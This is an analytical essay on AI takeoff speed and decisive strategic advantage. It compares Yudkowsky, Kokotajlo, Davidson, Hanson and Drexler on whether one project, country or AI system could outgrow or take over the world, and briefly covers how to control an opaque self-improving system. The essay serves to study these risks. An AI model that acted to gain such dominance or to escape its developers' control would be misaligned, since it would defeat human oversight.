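| *k* | Total improvements from the first 100 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 |
| 0.99 | 10,000 |
| 1 or more | No limit, until something else slows the process |

The step from 0.99 to 1 is the smallest in the table and has by far the largest effect. Nuclear weapons raise *k* to around 2.3 by squeezing the material with ordinary explosives. The first bomb needed a great many advances in physics, chemistry and engineering, but a device that stayed just below *k* = 1 would have produced no nuclear explosion at all, rather than a smaller one. So the effectiveness of explosives could jump by thousands of years' worth of earlier progress, even though much of the work behind the jump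 came in small pieces.

Yudkowsky stressed that nobody understands AI as well as Fermi understood neutrons, and he didn't claim that minds behave like uranium. He guessed that a runaway process could begin well before an AI surpassed people at everything. Evolution produced human brains without foresight, so an AI somewhat cleverer than evolution, but less clever than a computer scientist, might be able to improve itself if it tried enough designs quickly. A research group might also start a runaway process just by running a promising program on a hundred thousand times as much hardware. But researchers had often built programs that searched more widely or more cleverly than any before, and none had started such a process. He therefore put the chance that the next such program would do so at much less than half.

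Hanson could answer that the human case was a one-time gain, since a species can learn to accumulate knowledge only once. In examining this argument, Yudkowsky considered the possibility that humans have barely crossed the threshold, because they pass on knowledge slowly through speech and writing, while AI systems could copy complete skills from one another. But he also considered that going from no accumulation to a little might matter much more than going from a little to a lot, so better communication might add less than expected. He didn't think the historical record could settle the matter, but he concluded that humans had probably crossed some large thresholds and that it would be strange if none were left.

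That seems reasonable, but a threshold produces a decisive lead only if rivals don't cross it too. Chimpanzees never crossed the threshold of culture, but a competing AI laboratory that needs one more part, and knows that somebody has found it, might find it within months. Broad ability may also involve many separate thresholds. If translation, chemistry and robotics each improve suddenly but in different years, average performance across hundreds of tasks can still rise smoothly. It would not rise smoothly if one ability, such as AI research, sped up all the others.

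A feedback threshold would also give some warning, which a missing gear might not. In Fermi's pile, each step raised the neutron level, so an observer could see the process getting closer to sustaining itself. In the table, AI research at *k* = 0.99 is already a hundred times as productive as the human contribution alone.

### Compounding

If rivals cross the same threshold a month after the leader, the lead matters only if the leader can do a great deal in that month. Yudkowsky's report is mainly about whether it can, a question he calls the returns on cognitive reinvestment. In cognitive reinvestment, an AI improves its own thinking, then uses the improvement to make further ones. Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes.

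If *k* is below 1, each gain takes much more effort than the last and the process stops. Millions of machines as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann might then achieve only slightly more than one such machine could. If *k* is a little above 1, AI speeds up the world economy gradually, and each system improves mainly because of work done elsewhere. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it. If *k* is far above 1 and each round is short, one system can improve enormously before anyone else catches up.

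Yudkowsky expected the last outcome because AI can use its gains to improve its own mind. Farming, science and computers made people richer and better informed, but didn't let them enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. He also argued that evolution doesn't seem to have met sharply diminishing returns in improving intelligence. Human brains are only about four times as large as those of chimpanzees, and each improvement in our ancestors' brains doesn't appear to have taken ten times as long as the one before. He admitted that this is hard to measure. It is also indirect evidence about AI, since what was easy for evolution may be hard for engineers, and vice versa.

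The length of each round matters as much as the gain from it. An investment that grows by a tenth of a percent an hour grows about 6,300-fold in a year, far more than one that grows a hundredfold in a year. An AI trying to improve quickly would therefore rewrite its code rather than wait for a new chip factory.

Compounding can also turn small innovations into a large lead. Yudkowsky gives the example of an innovation that costs $1 million and improves everything a company does by 1 percent. A $10 million company would gain about $100,000 from it, far less than it costs, while a $1 billion company would gain about $10 million. The larger company can profit from many improvements that are not worthwhile for the smaller one, so its lead can grow without a big discovery.

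Yudkowsky recognised that whether one system pulls far ahead depends on whether knowledge is shared. When he wrote, China was growing faster than Australia because it could import knowledge that richer countries had produced. Chimpanzees fell further behind humans because human genes never reached them. He expected AI to be more like the second case, mainly because he thought the returns would be so high. If a trick made an AI superintelligent within five seconds, a rival would be unlikely to find it in the same five seconds. But he conceded that open-source chess programs had improved faster by sharing their methods, and that this and Hanson's argument about common standards made a shared takeoff easier to imagine.

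As Bostrom argued, faster growth makes an ordinary head start more valuable. If capability doubles every *D* months, a project that is *L* months ahead is 2^(*L*/*D*) times as capable as its rival. For a lead of six months this gives:

| Capability doubles every | Leader's capability relative to its rival |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 2 times |
| 3 months | 4 times |
| 2 months | 8 times |
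| 1 month | 64 times |

Kokotajlo (2019) built an argument on this effect in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. He accepted for the sake of argument that AI would bring something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster, and involve many projects. He still put the chance that one project would be able to take over the world at 30 percent or more.

Kokotajlo began with military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within a decade, and he thought that at several points since industrialisation, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it was thirty years earlier. If progress became 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be worth as much as a thirty-year lead had been. Leads that long are fairly common in technology.

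The leader could also pull ahead without innovating faster than everyone else combined, because it could use all the public discoveries plus its own secret ones, while its rivals had only the public ones and their own. Kokotajlo expected leaks to stay at roughly their present rate, because people would still be doing the leaking. Even with spies in the American atomic bomb project, the Soviet Union took four more years to build a bomb. Britain failed to keep its industrial technology at home, but he thought a whole economy leaks much more than one company. A project also wouldn't have to sell its discoveries to survive, since investors had supported DeepMind through years of heavy losses.

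He wrote that a six-month lead would be like 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution, but that range is too high. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster, as he assumed, six months would be like 5 to 50 years. It would match the thirty-year advantage only if progress were at least 60 times faster.

Kokotajlo later explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage) that he had made a more serious mistake by confusing a lead in ideas with a lead in time. He compared two projects that keep everything secret to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows while they stay three seconds apart. If most of the leader's progress comes from public discoveries, however, its rivals speed up too, and they soon need much less time to cover the same distance.

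As an invented example, suppose the leader has 100 private ideas, its rival needs a year to find that many, and each idea adds 1 percent to capability. The leader is then 2.7 times as capable as its rival. If research becomes ten times faster, the leader would need 1,000 private ideas to stay a year ahead, which would make it about 21,000 times as capable. But if most new ideas are public, its private stock might grow only to 150. It would then be 4.4 times as capable, even though its lead would have shrunk to about eight weeks.

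The leader's advantage still grew in this example, but much less than a constant lead in time would imply. A commenter on the review asked whether the ability to take over should depend on the lead in ideas, and Kokotajlo agreed that this might be a better measure. The 64-fold advantage at a one-month doubling time is calculated correctly, but it assumes that the rival stays six months behind while everything else speeds up. That is most likely if the leader does nearly all of its research privately with its own AI, which is also where Hanson's argument is weakest.

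Kokotajlo withdrew his original argument but not its conclusion. He thought one company doing 30 percent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for that conclusion to hold. Christiano, whose forecast Kokotajlo had started from, agreed that a major country might pull ahead and win a war easily, but didn't expect this of a company. Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't have to fight its government if it could gain control of it through lobbying and other political means.

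### Outgrowing the world

Tom Davidson studied the economic version of the argument in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Countries that all grow at the same steady rate keep their relative sizes, but Davidson expects advanced AI to make growth speed up as an economy gets larger, because output can pay for more AI and robots, which produce more output. In his simplest model, an economy that starts at size *Y*₀ has reached this size after time *t*:

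*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *cY*₀*t*)

The constant *c* sets the strength of the feedback. If two isolated economies start at sizes 2 and 1, with *c* at 0.05 and time in years, the larger is 3 times the size of the smaller after five years and 11 times the size after nine. The equation gives infinite output for the larger economy at ten years, so it can apply only until land, energy or something else runs short.

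Trade among other countries can stop a leader from pulling away. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if the other three-quarters traded with one another, they would form the larger economy and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country needs more than half of world output before it can pull away, which he finds plausible for a leader in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

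Even a country of that size depends on others. The most advanced chips require machines from ASML, a Dutch company, and most of the world would struggle to replace TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that manufactures them. One of Yudkowsky's own examples shows why a missing input can hold back a whole economy. Suppose a meal needs a bun and a hot dog. Each bun takes 1 unit of work. The first hot dog also takes 1 unit, but each one after that takes one unit more than the last. Nine meals take 54 units, 9 for the buns and 45 for the hot dogs. If a machine then makes the buns without any work, 54 units still aren't enough for ten meals, because ten hot dogs take 55. Very cheap thinking could likewise add little to output while machines or raw materials remain scarce.

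Davidson thinks a country might accept the loss of output from breaking off trade. If everyone's output fell to a third, a country that had more than half of world output would still have more than half. If growth were fast enough, it might recover within weeks. Just threatening to break off trade could also win it better terms of trade.

Davidson takes copying more seriously. A country behind the frontier can study products that others had to invent, as China and Japan did in the twentieth century. Companies in the leading country would compete to sell their technology abroad, and AI would be most valuable when combined with factories and workers, most of which are in other countries. For example, an American AI might tell German workers how to build better robots, and those robots would be in Germany. To stop such trade, a government would have to block sales that enrich its own companies.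 Davidson thinks this would take a large, well-coordinated effort, most likely by an alliance extending current export controls on AI chips.

In the LessWrong comments on *could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Kokotajlo argued against Davidson that copying would be too slow. People take months to dismantle a new product and learn how to make it, and he said they would not get faster just because another country's AI was inventing things 100 times faster. By the time they had copied a product, it would be obsolete. Davidson replied that the copiers would have AI too, so the disagreement then depended on how good that AI would be. He granted that in a very fast takeoff, a six-month lead might be like having a thousand times as many researchers, each much cleverer and thinking four times as fast, and that copying might then be too slow. But he expected the leader's software gains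 to run out eventually, which would give others time to catch up if robots and factories took years to multiply.

Suppliers might also slow the leader down. ASML could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and deal with a competitor. Kokotajlo thought a superintelligent system could buy the company, hire away its staff or steal its data. Davidson doubted that theft would work, because such firms already guard against it and much of what they know is in people's heads. He expected replacing ASML to take many months even with far better AI, and that delay could use up most of a six-month lead.

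By the same calculation, a single company would have a much harder time outgrowing the rest of the world. Davidson supposes that one has a monopoly on the best AI, owns $1 trillion of machines and factories, and has nine months before rivals catch up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of such capital. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion. But Davidson estimates that just after general AI arrives, doubling would take about a year, which would bring the company to only $1.7 trillion. He later decided that the calculation should start after the AI's rapid software improvement has finished, when it could design better robots. That improved the company's chances, but he still bet against it.

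Economic size may not be decisive. In the same discussion, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either country because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson accepted that he had overlooked this. He answered that the economic lead he was describing would bring a technological lead, which might in time let a country disable its rivals' weapons before they could retaliate. He called this more speculative than the rest of his argument. The leader would also have to stay ahead for longer, while its rivals still had their weapons and a strong reason to threaten to use them.

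## Whether Hanson and Drexler give the same reasons

A developer that keeps its best AI for its own research is a much bigger problem for Hanson's argument than for Drexler's. Hanson has to show that rivals would keep up. Drexler accepts that such a developer might gain a decisive advantage, and denies only that its AI must be a single self-improving agent. Their arguments are less alike than Hanson suggests with the phrase "somewhat similar".

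In the table, "asserted" means the author states the premise or argues for it, and "assumed" means he takes it for granted. "Absent" means his argument works without it, and "rejected" means he denies it. The entries for Drexler come from his 2019 report.

| Premise | Hanson | Drexler |
|---|---|---|
| Most progress comes from small innovations | Asserted. He told AI Impacts that most innovation is "lots of little things" | Absent. He says his model needs no assumptions about the content of AI technologies |
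| Rivals soon get each innovation | Asserted. In Open Philanthropy's notes, others have usually copied or complemented innovations "relatively quickly" | Absent. He sees research spread over many groups, but says private tools could open wide gaps |
| Separate systems can do broad work efficiently | Absent from his case against foom. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* he asserts that smaller is usually more efficient | Asserted. He sees little benefit in merging daily work in chemistry, finance and engineering |
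| AI can advance without a self-improving agent | Absent. He told AI Impacts that the first AIs would be "agents of us" | Asserted. He treats agents as products of AI research that it can do without |
| Progress has to be slow | Rejected. He told Open Philanthropy that massive increases in growth rates might come soon | Rejected. He sees no obvious limit to the pace of AI development |
| AI development will resemble earlier software development | Assumed, unless someone gives specific reasons to expect a difference | Assumed. He expects the structure of research to survive automation |

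In the first four rows, one man makes a claim that the other's argument doesn't need. Neither man rejects a claim the other makes in any of the six rows, so a reader can accept both arguments or either one alone. The gap is especially clear in Drexler's workshop slides, where he builds his model from six short questions, starting with where AI systems come from and ending with where automated research leads. None of the questions is about the size of an advance or who owns it.

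Hanson and Drexler also deny different things. Hanson denies that one project will outgrow the world, whether the winner would be the firm, its owners or an AI that had escaped from them. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, he gave Google as an example in 2016, saying that its software gave it a large advantage in its own industry, but one that was still small compared with the world economy. Drexler denies that an agent with its own goals must be able to take over, and even this depends on people having built strong defences beforehand.

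### Four combinations of innovations and tasks

To see how the two kinds of lumpiness combine, suppose ten firms each do a tenth of the world's AI work, divided equally among ten kinds of task. If innovations are small, the firms stay about equal, but if they are large, one firm finds a secret method that makes it twenty times as productive. Each firm runs ten separate services if tasks are divisible, or one system that does everything if they are not.

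| Innovations | Tasks | Leading firm's share of AI work | Largest system's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Divisible | 69% | 7% |
| Small | Indivisible | 10% | 10% |
| Large | Indivisible | 69% | 69% |
| Small | Divisible | 10% | 1% |

The size of innovations determines the leading firm's share, while the divisibility of tasks determines how much of that share one system holds. (If the secret method leaked to all ten firms, each would go back to 10 percent.)

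When innovations are large and tasks are divisible, the leading firm has a far better service than its rivals for developing other services. It can use this to build the best bridge inspector, drug designer and translator, and sell their work without revealing the method. Each service does a bounded job, and someone who tested all ten might find nothing wrong with any of them, but the firm's owners would still control more than two-thirds of the world's AI work. They might not need a general agent to abuse that position, because Drexler's examples of services include computer hacking and military strategy. Hanson's conclusion would then be false even though Drexler's design principles had worked as intended.

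Small innovations and indivisible tasks would produce the opposite result. Ten broad agents would compete, and none would be close to dominating the others, as Hanson expects. But each could plan, persuade and write software, so they would lack the safety that Drexler attributes to narrow tasks. Part of Drexler's approach might still work, since he thinks diverse systems of similar ability can criticise and test one another. He also reports a counterargument that very capable agents with the same knowledge and goals would behave almost identically, which would make them poor checks on each other. Hanson would rely instead on the agents' own need for laws and property rights.

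This combination looks more likely now than it did in 2019, because several firms sell very broad language models. Drexler has since accepted that such models considerably weaken his claim that a general agent would be harder to build than a set of services. He does not think they settle the matter, because developers still adapt general models to particular jobs.

If innovations are large and tasks indivisible, a single system does most of the world's AI work. This is close to the outcome Yudkowsky feared, and it defeats both arguments. Drexler does offer an emergency proposal for developers who find they have built an opaque system that can improve itself. They would go back to earlier, harmless versions and repeat the development with variations. The resulting systems would then compete to produce the most compact program that can still learn general skills. Such a program should contain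 no knowledge of geography, history or chemistry, and so would have no basis for making plans about the world. The idea is ingenious, but it requires developers who are still in control and willing to start again, so it would not help if the system had already surpassed them within a few days.

Both arguments hold only when innovations are small and tasks are divisible. Even then, criminals could misuse the services, and one firm's small private gains could compound if its rivals never got them.

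### Many parts and many developers

Both men think that broad ability consists of many narrower abilities. Drexler cites Adam Smith's observation that workers make pins faster when each does one step. He adds that people can learn organic chemistry, financial management and mechanical engineering in parallel, because each subject depends little on the others. He expects machine learning to benefit from the same separation. He thinks superhuman ability already exists in large organisations, where specialists do together what none could do alone. Hanson made much the same point when he called corporations superintelligences "of sorts".

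They also agree that improving AI takes many developers. Hanson thinks even a big idea needs smaller ideas to support it, and Drexler expects any AI system to be part of a wider research community whose combined ability exceeds that system's.

They draw different conclusions from this. Hanson expects a secretive project to fall behind, and his argument requires developers to work for different owners. Drexler's argument applies even within a single company, because he thinks who owns research is only loosely connected to how it divides into tasks. He also expects automation to increase the advantages of private tools and large corporate resources. Dividing research among many services is therefore no evidence that many firms will share what those services discover.

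### Whether many parts mean small innovations

Hanson connects the two kinds of lumpiness. In his interview with AI Impacts, he said that most tools are specific, whether people learn them at school or companies develop them, and that specific tools account for most of the total value. If each innovation improves one tool by some percentage, most innovations will add little to that total. He concluded that intelligence will also improve in small steps if it consists of many such tools. He acknowledged that people who think intelligence is fundamentally simple should expect a few large discoveries, and can say researchers haven't found them yet.

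His inference works only if no tool is much more important than the rest. Another of his examples shows how that condition can fail. He told AI Impacts that most programs spend most of their time running a few lines of code, so a program of 100,000 lines might spend 90 percent of its time on 100 of them. Hanson wanted to show that the other 99,900 lines still matter, and that someone could understand 90 percent of a brain's volume and still understand little of how it works. But the same program can improve suddenly, because doubling the speed of the 100 busy lines cuts its running time by 45 percent, while doubling the speed of all the others cuts it by only 5 percent.

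The inference also requires each innovation to improve only one tool or a few. In Drexler's model, though, one better training method could improve nearly everything that the development services produce. The more the narrow services rely on the same development services, the more of them a single discovery can improve. Drexler's services are therefore much less modular in how they are improved than in how they are used.

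Small innovations also don't imply that tasks are divisible. Hanson mentioned records of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800, which show fairly smooth improvement in speed or energy efficiency. Engineers improved locomotives through many changes to many parts, but a boiler can't pull anything by itself. Hanson's argument requires only that a system have many parts to improve. Drexler's requires parts that can do useful work separately, so that customers can buy them and engineers can test them one by one. A mind could have thousands of parts to improve, hardly any of which could do useful work separately.

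Hanson's favourite measure of lumpiness, the distribution of citations, doesn't settle whether intelligence is simple. He told AI Impacts that the most-cited papers receive a fairly small fraction of all citations, and that the distribution looks the same in every academic field, including mathematics. He took this as evidence that research isn't very lumpy. But if mathematics and biology have the same distribution, it may reflect how academics cite each other more than the size of the ideas in each field. Hanson allowed that fields might differ in some more fundamental way that citations don't show.

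He also suggested a better test, in which researchers would build systems with different architectures, vary how much work goes into filling each one with content, and measure how much the architecture matters. A better architecture that improved performance by 10 percent would be worth having but would not put anyone far ahead, while one that improved it a hundredfold might let one team suddenly outclass the others. This would directly test Hanson's claim about innovation, but not whether separate services can replace a general system.

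### How independent the agreement is

Similar conclusions are better evidence if two people reach them separately than if one learned from the other. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson wrote that Drexler's vision "seems built on" the 1988 work on markets inside computers. That work, by Miller and Drexler, presented markets as a natural next step for computer science, which was already moving away from central control.

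Hanson knew this work early. Miller and Drexler thanked him, in a long list of people, for suggestions on it twenty years before his debate with Yudkowsky, so the two arguments did not come from strangers who happened to agree.

It is harder to tell whether Hanson influenced the 2019 report. Drexler thanks dozens of people in it, including Miller, Yudkowsky and Bostrom, but not Hanson. He also apologises to anyone he has left out and says he made little effort to give proper credit for ideas, so the omission is only weak evidence that Hanson had no influence.

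Some evidence suggests that Drexler reached his view independently. Peter McCluskey, whom Hanson quotes in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, noticed that Drexler had made a similar change to his ideas about nanotechnology, replacing tiny robots that copy themselves with factories. Drexler later replaced an AI that improves itself with a whole system of AI development. Hanson had criticised Drexler's factories in 1999 for being too self-sufficient, so they did not agree about everything despite their interest in markets.

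Hanson and Drexler both assume that past software is a good guide to AI, and this shared assumption matters more than who influenced whom. McCluskey thought the situation was new enough that people should distrust Drexler's extrapolation from standard software practice. The same doubt applies to Hanson, who used the past half-century of software to judge how widely useful an advance in AI is likely to be. If AI turns out to be very different from earlier software, both arguments could fail.

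A shared assumption can remove most of the benefit of having a second argument. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that each argument has a 30 percent chance of being wrong. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong 9 percent of the time. But suppose that 30 percent includes a 20 percent chance that AI is so unlike earlier software that both arguments fail together. If their remaining errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong rises to about 21 percent.

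Hanson told Open Philanthropy that experience in computer science makes a sudden takeoff seem more likely, while experience in economics makes it seem less likely. Two people who had spent decades thinking about markets might easily overestimate how well a market describes AI.

Still, some developments would count against only one of them. If a laboratory kept a large lead secret for years, Hanson would be wrong, but Drexler's model could still be right. If one general system did everything better and more cheaply than specialized systems, Drexler's forecast would probably be wrong, but Hanson could still be right because rival firms could own general systems of about equal quality.

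### What each would do about it

In 2019 Hanson told AI Impacts that it was too early for most work on AI risk, because people would know more later and resources saved now would pay for more work then. He asked his interviewers to imagine people in the year 1000 trying to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction. Engineers can work out how a nuclear plant might fail by examining its design pipe by pipe, but an abstract description of a future system gives them much less to work with. He thought that 100 people, or perhaps only ten, were enough for the abstract thinking. He also worried that too many early warnings would make the public ignore a real danger, much as people have stopped listening to enthusiasts who keep announcing that it is time to colonise space.

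Hanson didn't think clever machines were an unusual threat either. Economists have long studied the agency problem, the difficulty of getting someone who works for you to serve your interests. He said their research doesn't show that the problem gets worse when the agent is smarter. He also pointed out that human values have changed enormously without AI, so excluding machines from the future would not preserve our values.

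Hanson relied mainly on competition and law to control AI, so he wanted to remove policies that favour large technology firms. This advice works best if many firms have roughly equal power, as his argument about innovation predicts. If that prediction is wrong, competition and law are both weaker remedies, because a firm that does 69 percent of the world's AI work has little to fear from competitors, and a government that depends on the firm may find it hard to enforce the law against it.

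Drexler agrees with Hanson that smaller problems usually come before larger ones. Scientists produced low-power nuclear chain reactions before nuclear explosions, and small aircraft crashed before large ones did. But he doesn't think this is a reason to wait, because people can already predict what kinds of things future developers will know, though not exactly what they will learn, and can plan around that now. He was also less sure than Hanson that advanced AI was far off, since better software might bring unusually fast change on existing computers.

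Drexler's advice is mostly about design. Developers can limit what information a system receives, train it for a narrow job and control what it remembers by returning it to a saved state. They can also have some systems propose plans and others look for faults in them. He wants safety guidelines to begin with good practices that developers already follow, which would take them little extra effort. Hanson's point about saving resources is therefore a weak objection to the guidelines. His complaint about abstract planning applies better to Drexler's sketch of worldwide security services, which even Drexler says raises more questions than it answers.

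Hanson's advice to wait is also much less persuasive now by his own standard, because he wanted engineers to work on concrete systems, and businesses now use general-purpose models for many kinds of work. Drexler has written that language models made the risks he described more concrete and more urgent.

Drexler's design rules don't determine who owns the services. He says governments might want to centralise powerful capabilities to make them easier to control, or divide them among organisations so that each needs the others and can see more of what they are doing. He doesn't choose between these options, whereas Hanson clearly prefers many competing firms. The choice matters most if innovations are large and tasks divisible, because then a firm could follow all of Drexler's design advice and still dominate.

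Each man also suggested something to measure. Hanson told AI Impacts about ratings of how automated some 800 kinds of American job were over twenty years. About 25 mostly ordinary features of the jobs predicted half of the variation in automation, and changes in automation had almost no effect on wages or employment. He proposed watching for a break in these patterns. Drexler recommended watching the automation of AI research as an early sign of faster progress. Drexler's measure would probably show a private lead sooner, since a laboratory could automate much of its own research before its products changed hundreds of other occupations. But outsiders could use it only if laboratories published the figures or let someone check them.
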